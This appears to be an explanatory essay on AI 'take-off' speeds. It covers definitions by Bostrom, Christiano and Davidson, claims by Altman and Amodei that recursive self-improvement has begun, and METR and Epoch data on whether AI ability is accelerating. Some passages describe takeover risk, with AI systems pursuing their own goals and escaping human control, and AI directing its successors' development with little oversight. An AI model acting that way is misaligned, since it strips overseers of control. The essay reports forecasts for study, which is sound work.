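# Soft take-off: whether AI's rapid growth has already begun, and whether governments can still forecast it

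## What does "soft take-off" mean?

Take-off is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. A soft take-off is continuous and lasts long enough for people to notice it and respond. A hard take-off is so fast or abrupt that they have little time to do either. Many authors call these "slow" and "fast" take-off instead.

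The term "soft take-off" grew out of an idea from the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated that a sufficiently clever machine could design a cleverer one, which could do the same in turn. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they call the burst of progress that might follow, with years of advances made in months or less, an intelligence explosion. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, distinguished soft from hard take-off by how long the loop takes. A hard take-off carries AI from human level to superintelligence (ability far beyond any person's) in minutes, hours or days, while a soft one takes many months or years. Sarma conceded that no precise boundary exists, but drew the distinction because a soft take-off may give people a chance to step in if the first systems have design flaws.

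A soft take-off is gradual but still fast. In 2021 the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated take-off online, with Christiano arguing for the soft view and Yudkowsky for the hard one. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a commentary on that debate, describes the soft view as a steady ramp in investment and ability with no great jumps. On this view, by the time artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all the thinking work a person can do) arrives, AI has already had a major impact on society and output has been growing extremely fast for several years. On the hard view, the abrupt change comes with AGI itself.

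Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives several reasons why the speed of take-off matters. A slower take-off leaves more time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which nobody can do anything about it. Safety researchers have longer to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Progress also has time to spread, so a single company or state is less likely to get far ahead of the rest. But weaker AI also has longer to upset the balance of power between countries before AGI appears.

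### Arrival date, speed and smoothness

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when some AI milestone will arrive. Take-off speed is how fast things change around the milestone, so someone can expect AGI very soon and still expect a soft take-off. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this combination. In a RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the example of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives very early, to point out that reaching AGI soon does not imply that the path from there to far superhuman systems will be discontinuous.

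The speed of take-off and the date AGI arrives are related in two opposing ways. If the difficulty of building AGI stays fixed, a slower take-off brings AGI *earlier*, because the weaker systems along the way do more to speed up research. But the difficulty is uncertain, and Davidson finds that if AGI turns out to be easy to build, it comes sooner and the take-off is faster. So someone who expects AGI sooner because it now looks easier to build should also expect a faster take-off.

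Smoothness is a separate matter from speed. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes how people shifted from framing the dispute as fast against slow to framing it as continuous against discontinuous. The two distinctions are easy to confuse, but a continuous curve can be extremely steep. Davidson's model has no sudden jumps, since ability rises continuously with research effort, yet in a tenth of its runs the whole transition takes less than ten months, which is too short for most legislatures to pass a law. A soft take-off in the usual sense requires both the absence of a jump and enough calendar time to act.

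Definitions also differ on what is speeding up. Davidson separates a take-off in capabilities (how quickly AI gets better) from a take-off in impact (how quickly its effects on the world grow). Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, comes between the two. Regulation could hold back a very capable AI for decades, so a fast take-off in capabilities could come with a slow one in impact. In a 2017 note, Sarma insisted that take-off speed refers only to the AI's level of intelligence, not to the changes people see around them. Sarma also argued that a hard take-off would be less disruptive than a soft one, provided the designers had got the system's goals right, because a more intelligent system would act with more skill. The argument depends almost entirely on that proviso, but it usefully separates speed from disruption.

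### How Bostrom, Christiano and Davidson measure it

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured take-off from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents for such forecasts, quotes his three classes: a slow take-off lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Weeks are left unclassified. Bostrom's definition covers only AI capability, so a take-off could begin and end inside one laboratory before it affected the economy.

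Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, measured take-off speed by economic growth rather than elapsed time. He expected a slow take-off, meaning that world output would double over some four-year interval before it doubled over any one-year interval.

That definition uses doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a steady growth rate. For a yearly growth rate *g*, the doubling time in years is $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in eight years, it must grow by about 9% a year; to double in four years, by about 19% a year; and to double in one year, by 100%.

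The four-year doubling must finish before the one-year doubling starts, because otherwise any explosive year would complete the four-year doubling by itself. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%. It has multiplied by 2.2 before the explosive year, so Christiano would count this as slow. If output instead grows by 3% a year for three years, then by 30%, then by 100%, it has risen by only 42% before the explosive year, and the take-off is fast even though the final year is the same.

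Even Christiano's "slow" take-off would be unprecedented, because it has to include a four-year doubling of world output. Davidson calculated past doubling times from a data set by the economist David Roodman. The doubling that ended in 1820 took about 223 years, and the one that ended in 1913 took 33. The fastest on record ended in 1977 and took 15 years, while the latest, which ended in 2019, took 19. A four-year doubling would be almost four times as fast as the 1977 one.

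Davidson also restated the definition in terms of the ratio between each doubling time and the next. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more a fast take-off and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. In 2017, Christiano guessed that the ratio would be about 2 throughout. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then ratios slightly below 2, so his central forecast falls between fast and slow.

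Davidson's main measure, though, is again based on capability, and it starts much earlier than Bostrom's. His summary, published in 2023 by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for, defines take-off as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching and could do so within a year if they made it a priority, not that they have already done so. AI at the 20% mark could add something like $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but notes that a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, and that at 50% the world would already look transformed.

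Davidson's estimate is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted upwards for better algorithms) needed to train the 100% system rather than the 20% one. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. Rising human investment alone would cover about half an order of magnitude a year, so the full distance would take eight years. A more careful treatment of the bottlenecks raises the estimate to twelve years, and including the speed-up from partly automated research lowers it to about five. He then ran the model many times with different values for its uncertain inputs, and the median fell to about three years.

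| Chance that take-off is shorter than the figure shown | Davidson's model (years) | Davidson's own judgement (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

The model's figures assume that full automation arrives by 2100. Davidson's personal figures are more spread out at both ends because he adjusted the output by eye for things the model leaves out, mainly sudden breakthroughs near AGI and delays in training and deploying systems. He described these probabilities as "massively in flux". The result depends heavily on the size of the gap, and he found only weak evidence about it in biology and machine learning.

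Two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether a take-off was slow, because definitions differ. Bostrom would call a three-year transition moderate, while Sarma in 2017 would have called it soft. On Christiano's test it could go either way, depending on how much AI had added to output before the explosive year. The definitions also cover different periods. Davidson's interval ends at human-level AI, which is where Bostrom's begins, and Davidson guessed that Bostrom's would take less than a year. Sarma and colleagues confuse the two at one point in their survey, describing Davidson's measure as the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI, which is Bostrom's measure.

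### The dispute over output as a yardstick

A major practical advantage of Christiano's definition is that statisticians already measure output. His critics think output is the wrong thing to measure, or that it would reveal a take-off too late.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI part starts tiny and grows much faster than the rest, total output, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), hardly changes until the two parts are almost the same size. Growth figures would then show a sudden leap even if the technology had improved gradually for years. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* adds that governments might keep AI out of sectors such as housing and medicine, so very strong systems could exist without making everybody rich. Davidson partly agrees, since a house needs bricks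 and land however much thinking goes into it. In his model, an infinite supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of machinery and the level of technology stay fixed. He also warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do.

Yudkowsky went furthest, saying in a 2021 exchange with Christiano that he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly. He reasoned that weaker AI runs into obstacles that have little to do with intelligence. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour gains almost nothing if approval takes just as long as before. He expected this to continue until some system was capable enough to bypass the bureaucracy altogether.

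Christiano argued against all this. He said that a cruder version of a machine is easier to build than the finished one, and that a cruder AGI would have almost as big an impact, so somebody will build it first and make a lot of money from it. He thought the history of technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Yudkowsky accepted that precursors always exist but denied that they have to matter. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but far less than 10% of its effect on the world. Christiano had already argued against the comparison on the grounds that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas developers do select AI systems for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that, even so, a small change to a brain had opened up a huge range of abilities at once, so AI developers might stumble on a similar change.

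I find it hard to see how analogy could settle this.

Sales are better evidence, and Christiano turned to them when he replied to the objection about the AI part of the economy. In his example, AI simply replaces human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100% of human output to 300%, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling starts, AI produces about 1% of what humans do. AI alone nearly doubles the total over those four years, and ordinary human growth pushes it past a full doubling, so the take-off is just barely slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the one-year doubling would start when AI stood at only an eighth of human output. The total would have risen by roughly a quarter in the four years before, and the take-off would be fast.

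In this simple version, whether take-off is fast depends on whether AI output more than triples each year. Christiano thought it was growing faster than that when he wrote, but he expected growth to slow because people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, factories and computers take time to build, and investment cannot keep multiplying forever. He had raised his estimate of the chance of a fast take-off, by his own definition, from 30% to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability in cases close to the boundary. He gave less than a 10% chance to something like a sudden leap out of nowhere.

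That reply is a large concession to the critics. If nearly half the probability goes to "fast", and most of those worlds are near misses, then the test can classify a transition as "fast" even if everyone living through it would call it gradual. Christiano suggested instead watching how much AI earns before it becomes transformative. Revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow take-off very likely. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. He estimated that revenue was then in the billions and growing perhaps two- to fourfold a year. That is evidence against the view that weaker systems are useless, but it leaves open whether revenue will reach the trillions before a much stronger system arrives. A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence of a slow take-off, but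 its absence is only weak evidence against one, especially early on.

### Three versions of "it has begun"

A person who says that a soft take-off has already begun may be making any of three claims.

One version of the claim is that AI ability is accelerating, meaning that its doubling time is getting shorter. A quantity that doubles every seven months, year after year, is growing fast but at a constant rate. This version is the closest to Bostrom's and Davidson's definitions, although Davidson's take-off starts only at the 20% mark and Bostrom's only at human-level AI, even if progress has already sped up.

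Another is that AI is speeding up its own development, so that the feedback loop Good imagined has begun. Sarma and colleagues caution that automating a growing share of AI research does not guarantee faster results, because the extra automation may now be needed just to keep progress at its old pace. They also note that the best data on the question, such as internal productivity figures, belong to the laboratories.

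The remaining claim is that the economy is accelerating. To meet Christiano's definition, growth has to rise from around 3% a year to an average of about 19% a year over four years. People who expect a gradual take-off generally think that AI capability and economic change will stay closely linked. Those who expect a rapid one think that AI could advance quickly inside laboratories while economic growth stays the same.

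## Who says take-off has already begun, and why?

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". He admitted that it did not feel like much, since people still died of disease and robots did not walk the streets. But hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, and scientists were telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive. He thought AI's most important use was in AI research, because doing a decade's research in a year would change the pace of everything else. He called this use "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that no AI system was rewriting its own code unaided.

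When Altman says take-off has begun, he mainly means that AI has started to speed up its own development. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, notes that his forecast rests on several feedback loops running at once. He says two have already started: AI helps researchers build better AI, and the money AI earns pays for more data centres. The loop in which robots build more robots is, in his words, not far off. He also says that progress will keep accelerating, but gives no measurement of it. He writes about the wider economy in the future tense, and expects abundance in the 2030s.

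Fifteen months later, Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made a more specific claim. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI. This combines two versions of the take-off claim, that AI's abilities are improving faster and that AI's part in research is the cause. If Amodei's date is right, the big acceleration came about a year after Altman said take-off had started.

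Amodei says that recursive self-improvement is "starting to happen" across the industry. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* interprets this to mean that the process has begun but is not yet fully autonomous, and his later writing supports that reading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, which would make little sense if it had already arrived. He doesn't claim that the take-off is soft. He fears that self-improvement will advance faster than people can understand and control it, and wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up.

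Altman has moved towards Amodei's position. In 2025 he hoped the world would pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully". By September 2026 he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*. Both men run companies whose value rises when investors believe AI is accelerating, so their word alone is weak evidence.

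### The argument, step by step

Those who think a soft take-off has already begun argue, roughly, that AI is improving fast by historical standards and now contributes to its own improvement, while people come to see each advance as normal and carry on. They conclude that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is under way.

Evidence that AI is improving quickly is easy to find. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that the best models' task horizon in software engineering rose fourfold in a year, from 41 minutes at the end of 2024 to 2 hours 53 minutes at the end of 2025. Task horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the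 task takes a skilled human.

Some outside evidence also supports the claim that AI is contributing to its own improvement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as before. Greater use of AI in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026).

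Altman describes how rapid progress comes to seem normal: "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". People marvel that AI can write a good paragraph, and soon ask when it will write a good novel. Transformer gives a more mundane reason. OpenAI was finding that improvements to its models no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, since the existing ones could already say which film to watch or how old a president was. The gains of 2025 showed up mostly in coding agents, programs that carry out long programming jobs by themselves, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use.

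This step weakens the argument overall. If people stop noticing the advances, even a gradual transition can catch them unprepared, as Transformer warns.

Altman's premises also don't show that the take-off will be soft. One would expect fast progress, some self-improvement and a public used to both in the early years of a soft take-off, but also a year before a hard one. His conclusion depends on the pace staying manageable, which he asserts without argument when he says that living through the change will probably feel "impressive but manageable". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for the essay but criticised this reassurance. He thought Altman was telling readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

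### Two denials

People who use Christiano's definition say take-off has not started. World output has not doubled in four years, and AI has had no obvious effect on its growth. On this view, there has been no take-off to observe, so there is little evidence yet about whether it will be slow.

They also raise a problem for anyone who says that a soft take-off has begun and expects superintelligence soon. In 2018 Christiano expected AI that was merely very powerful to push growth to something like 50% a year, years before incredibly powerful AI arrived. The strongest systems would therefore appear in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. The world of 2026 has not been transformed in this way, so if superintelligence arrived in the next year or two, the take-off would be what Christiano called fast.

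Defenders of the claim reply that the old picture was too simple. People thought of take-off as the period between AGI and superintelligence, and assumed that any system able to do research mathematics or write large programs would already be AGI. Instead, developers have built systems that are better than most people at some of these things and worse at others. Defenders therefore say that take-off has begun, but unevenly. The two sides largely agree on the facts but disagree about which of them to call "take-off".

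The output definition, at least, sets a deadline, because a four-year doubling of world output that began when Altman wrote would have to finish by the middle of 2029. If output grew by 3% in each of the first two years, it would have to grow by about 37% in each of the last two.

The other argument against take-off having begun is that progress, though fast, does not yet sustain itself, because it still depends mostly on people and money. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (November 2026) that after METR's study appeared, some sceptics observed that Anthropic's gains seemed to come from spending on computing power, which was growing even faster than the gains. The same essay cites a share-sale filing in which Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which implies that it had not yet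 done so. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) defends the view that AI is a normal technology, but says this holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement.

Altman and Amodei would accept much of this, since neither says AI runs its own development. The disagreement is over whether a loop that still needs thousands of researchers and a huge supply of new chips counts as the start of a take-off.

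### Would any exponential look like this?

Altman describes technological progress as a curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He means this to be reassuring, but every steady exponential looks that way from every point on it. If a quantity doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a computer chip did for decades, the next ten years will add 31 times its present level, while the last ten added less than its present level. Someone in 1995 would have seen the same curve and could have announced a take-off with as much justification.

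AI's role in AI research does not answer the objection, because earlier technologies also helped produce themselves. Iron tools helped people make more iron, and by 1995 engineers were using computers to design computers. Ball calls this "weak recursion", meaning that a technology is a key input into its own production, and distinguishes it from a strong kind. He notes that people have long used AI to improve AI, and is alarmed only by the prospect of companies letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight.

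A little mathematics shows why feedback is not enough. Let *A* be AI ability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{1+\varepsilon}$$

where *k* is a constant and ε measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If ε is zero, better AI does bring more improvement, in exact proportion, yet the doubling time never changes. That is an ordinary exponential. If ε is 0.5, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and growth runs away. If ε is −0.5, each takes about 141% as long, and the loop fizzles. So the question is whether AI's contribution is large enough to keep shortening the doubling time. The answer depends partly on the choice of yardstick, because a scale on which ability rises in a straight line can be the logarithm of one on which it doubles every few months.

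The year 1850 is a harder case than 1995. Davidson's historical figures show that the doubling time of world output was shrinking then, so growth was faster than exponential. A Victorian could have pointed to that and to machines that made machines, and would have been right that a great transition had begun. But the transition took more than a century, and output never came close to doubling in four years. The case shows that real acceleration, driven by real feedback, can continue for generations and then stop.

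The objection therefore seriously weakens Altman's argument from a smooth curve, but it does much less to weaken Amodei's claim that the rate changed at a particular time. Nobody could have said in 1995 that AI's growth rate had jumped that summer because AI was building AI. But Amodei was writing in September about a change that began around the summer, and a few months is a short time in which to tell a new trend from a temporary speed-up.

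His version is also easier to disprove. It would be false if, a year or two from now, AI ability were doubling no faster than it was before the summer of 2026. It would be half false if ability were doubling faster, but only because of extra computing power.

Altman's version can't be tested without dates and thresholds. He did date some forecasts, saying that 2026 would probably bring systems that find novel insights and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The 2026 forecast looks good. BetaKit (2026) reports that AI fuelled a surge of advances in mathematics that October which, in Christiano's view, surpassed those of the whole previous decade. But successful forecasts of what AI will do next show only that progress has continued, which would also happen under steady exponential growth. Only later events could refute the claim that take-off is soft, such as a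 leap from present systems to uncontrollable ones within a few months.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano, whose definition the sceptics rely on, now thinks that such a leap may be close. He has since run safety at the United States government's main AI agency and joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he spoke only for himself when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety, in Toronto. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control and people would be powerless to stop them. He thought most of the risk lay later in that period, but saw some even in the next six to twelve months. He said that no model or set of past cases could supply a proper number, but his own feeling was that the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily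 as they could.

In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from the same month (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

He reasons partly by analogy with mathematics. The October surge alarmed many people in the field, and in his second lecture, which BetaKit covered, he asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He admitted that machine learning is messier and has more bottlenecks in computing power. But it also gets more money and attention, because the leading companies are trying to automate it. The bottlenecks may matter more than he allows. Software can often check a proof with little computing power, while a new idea in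 machine learning may need an expensive training run before anyone knows whether it works.

Zvi also quotes him as saying that the evidence from Anthropic and METR fits a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress over six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and limited computing power. Asked to look back on his record, he said his most obvious error was that things had moved "way faster than I anticipated".

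Christiano has changed his mind about the timing, but Zvi says the world he now describes is otherwise remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016. The comparison holds for how Christiano expects AI to progress. He still expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with research speeding up as they take over more of it, and he does not suggest that one secret insight will suddenly change everything. He had argued against Yudkowsky that weaker systems would matter before the strongest arrived, and those weaker systems are now doing the mathematics.

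But his take-off was slow mostly because of its timing. Suppose that superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027 and world output then doubles during 2028. For this to count as slow under his definition, output would also have to double over the four years from 2024 to 2027. After three years of growth at about 3%, that would require growth of 83% in 2027 alone. In this scenario, he would be wrong to expect the economy to be visibly transformed years before superintelligence. The take-off could still meet his definition of slow if factories and power stations took so long to build that output doubled gradually after superintelligence, but he expected the gradual doubling to come first.

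The reversal is smaller than it looks. He had already come to think a fast take-off nearly as likely as a slow one, and his one-in-three figure means he thinks superintelligence is twice as likely to take longer than a year as not. He also now wants to influence the speed as well as predict it. He would have the leading laboratories pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because he thinks they otherwise won't be able to slow down when it matters. In the Patel interview, which is Zvi's source, he said there was "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth.

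### Kokotajlo against Erdil

Later in November Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they mainly disagree about how likely it is that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave the feedback loop that would cause such an explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

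That loop is the crucial part. In what researchers call a software-only singularity, the supply of computing power stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI finds ways to use both more efficiently, which produces better AI again, and this continues through many tenfold improvements before it stops. Ten years of progress might then take six months. In the equation above, ε would have to stay positive through many of those improvements without any new chips. Erdil thinks the evidence so far is too thin to justify much confidence in this.

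Kokotajlo bases his view on how close the laboratories seem to be to fully automating AI research. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that they will do so in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He thinks the weaknesses of present systems, such as the enormous amount of data they need to learn anything, would then disappear relatively quickly. His colleagues at the AI Futures Project had just moved their forecasts earlier in response to METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of that change but put the chance of full automation in 2027 somewhat below even. He also warned that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can shift the date of a milestone a lot.

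Kokotajlo forecasts a hard take-off, with the present as its run-up. Erdil is not defending a soft take-off either, though his forecast comes closer to what the word "soft" suggests. His median date for full automation is 2040, but he still sees a 10% or 20% chance that the next three years will be explosive. According to Patel, the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that either was high enough that a serious plan is needed.

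Their forecasts for 2027 are far enough apart to test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

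## Is AI ability growing faster than before?

Ordinary test scores are a poor way to find out whether AI ability is growing faster than before. They stop at 100%, and nobody can say whether going from 40% to 50% is as big an advance as going from 80% to 90%. METR's task horizon tries to avoid both problems by measuring how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person.

### How METR builds a task horizon

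Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They began by timing people with relevant expertise on software engineering and research tasks. According to the blog emptysqua.re, METR paid these testers extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. METR then defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful testers' times (an average that one very slow person affects less). This excludes testers who ran out of time, so it probably understates how long the hardest tasks take.

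AI models then attempt the same tasks with no time limit. They mostly succeed at the short ones and fail more often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One can write the chance that a model succeeds at a task that takes a skilled person time *t* as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the task horizon and β measures how sharply success falls off with length. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for such tasks, and it may be hopeless at other kinds of hour-long work.

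Requiring a higher success rate makes the time horizon much shorter. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%. On a curve through those two points, the 99% horizon would be about eight seconds, though the curve is not reliable that far out. For this reason, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the well-known graph of 50% horizons does not measure reliability.

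He is right about the level, but the level matters less for deciding whether progress has sped up. If the 80% horizon were always a fourteenth of the 50% horizon, the two would double at the same rate. Nathan Witkin thinks the measure has almost no substance, but even he accepts in *Against the METR graph* that the two horizons have risen at similar rates.

### The doubling times

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. In January 2026 METR re-estimated 14 later models on a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of the results:

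| Model | Released | Task horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019. It doubled every 131 days counting only models released since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those released since 2024. Over a year, those rates would multiply the horizon by roughly 3.6, 7 and 17.

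The three doubling times cover overlapping periods, so the fall from one to the next doesn't by itself show that growth keeps accelerating. A single speed-up around the start of 2024 would put them in the same order. A line fitted from 2019 would average several slow years with two fast ones, while a line fitted from 2024 would cover only the fast ones.

The choice of tasks affects the answer too. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's older set of 170 tasks and 131 days on the new set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but says it probably measures a slightly different trend.

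Human time may also be an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty barely increased as human time rose from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

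The best models crossed the easy stretch in 2024, so some of that year's apparent acceleration may come from the test itself. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on METR's new tasks. By December, OpenAI's o1 had reached 40 minutes, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The test can't explain all of the acceleration, because the horizon went from 60 to 320 minutes between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, well beyond the easy stretch. Between those two models, it doubled about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run rate of once every 196 days.

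### A broader index

The research organisation Epoch AI has a measure that covers more than software. Its capabilities index combines 37 tests into one score per model. The principle is easiest to see in a similar index, for mathematics alone, that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes. There the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

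where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The benefit of this method is that researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two took different tests, as long as other models link them.

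Epoch found that the best score on its main index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

A rising straight line on this index corresponds to steady doubling on METR's scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that a five-point gain corresponds to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, and at 15 points a year, every four months. The first is close to METR's long-run doubling time, and the second to its doubling time since 2023. But the rule comes from models that METR tested, so the match is only weak confirmation.

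### One step up, or continuing acceleration?

Growth in AI ability can speed up once and then hold steady at the faster rate, as it would if doubling times ran 7, 7, 4, 4 and 4 months. It can also keep accelerating, as it would if they ran 7, 5.6, 4.5, 3.6 and 2.9 months. Only the second pattern would suggest a runaway feedback loop.

Epoch tried to tell such patterns apart in April 2026 using four measures: its main index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It checked how well each curve predicted the later data, mainly over the next six months, then added another observation to the early data and repeated the test. Testing against later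 data is a good safeguard because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and OpenAI's first was o1. They brought a one-off jump in scores, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. This favours a step up to a faster trend, but Epoch couldn't rule out continuing acceleration because several steadily steepening curves predicted almost as well.

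WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect an acceleration with confidence.

Reasoning models are a plausible but imprecise explanation for the acceleration. Epoch dates the acceleration in its main index to April 2024, months before o1 came out. It also notes that several things changed at about the same time, including how much computing power models used to answer questions and how heavily developers relied on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success.

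The study also ended too early to test Amodei's claim that progress became drastically faster around the summer of 2026. Later scores on the main index give that claim little support. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year, which is almost the same as the rate since April 2024. METR's newest work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the result as continued exponential improvement in some abilities, which fits a fast, steady trend.

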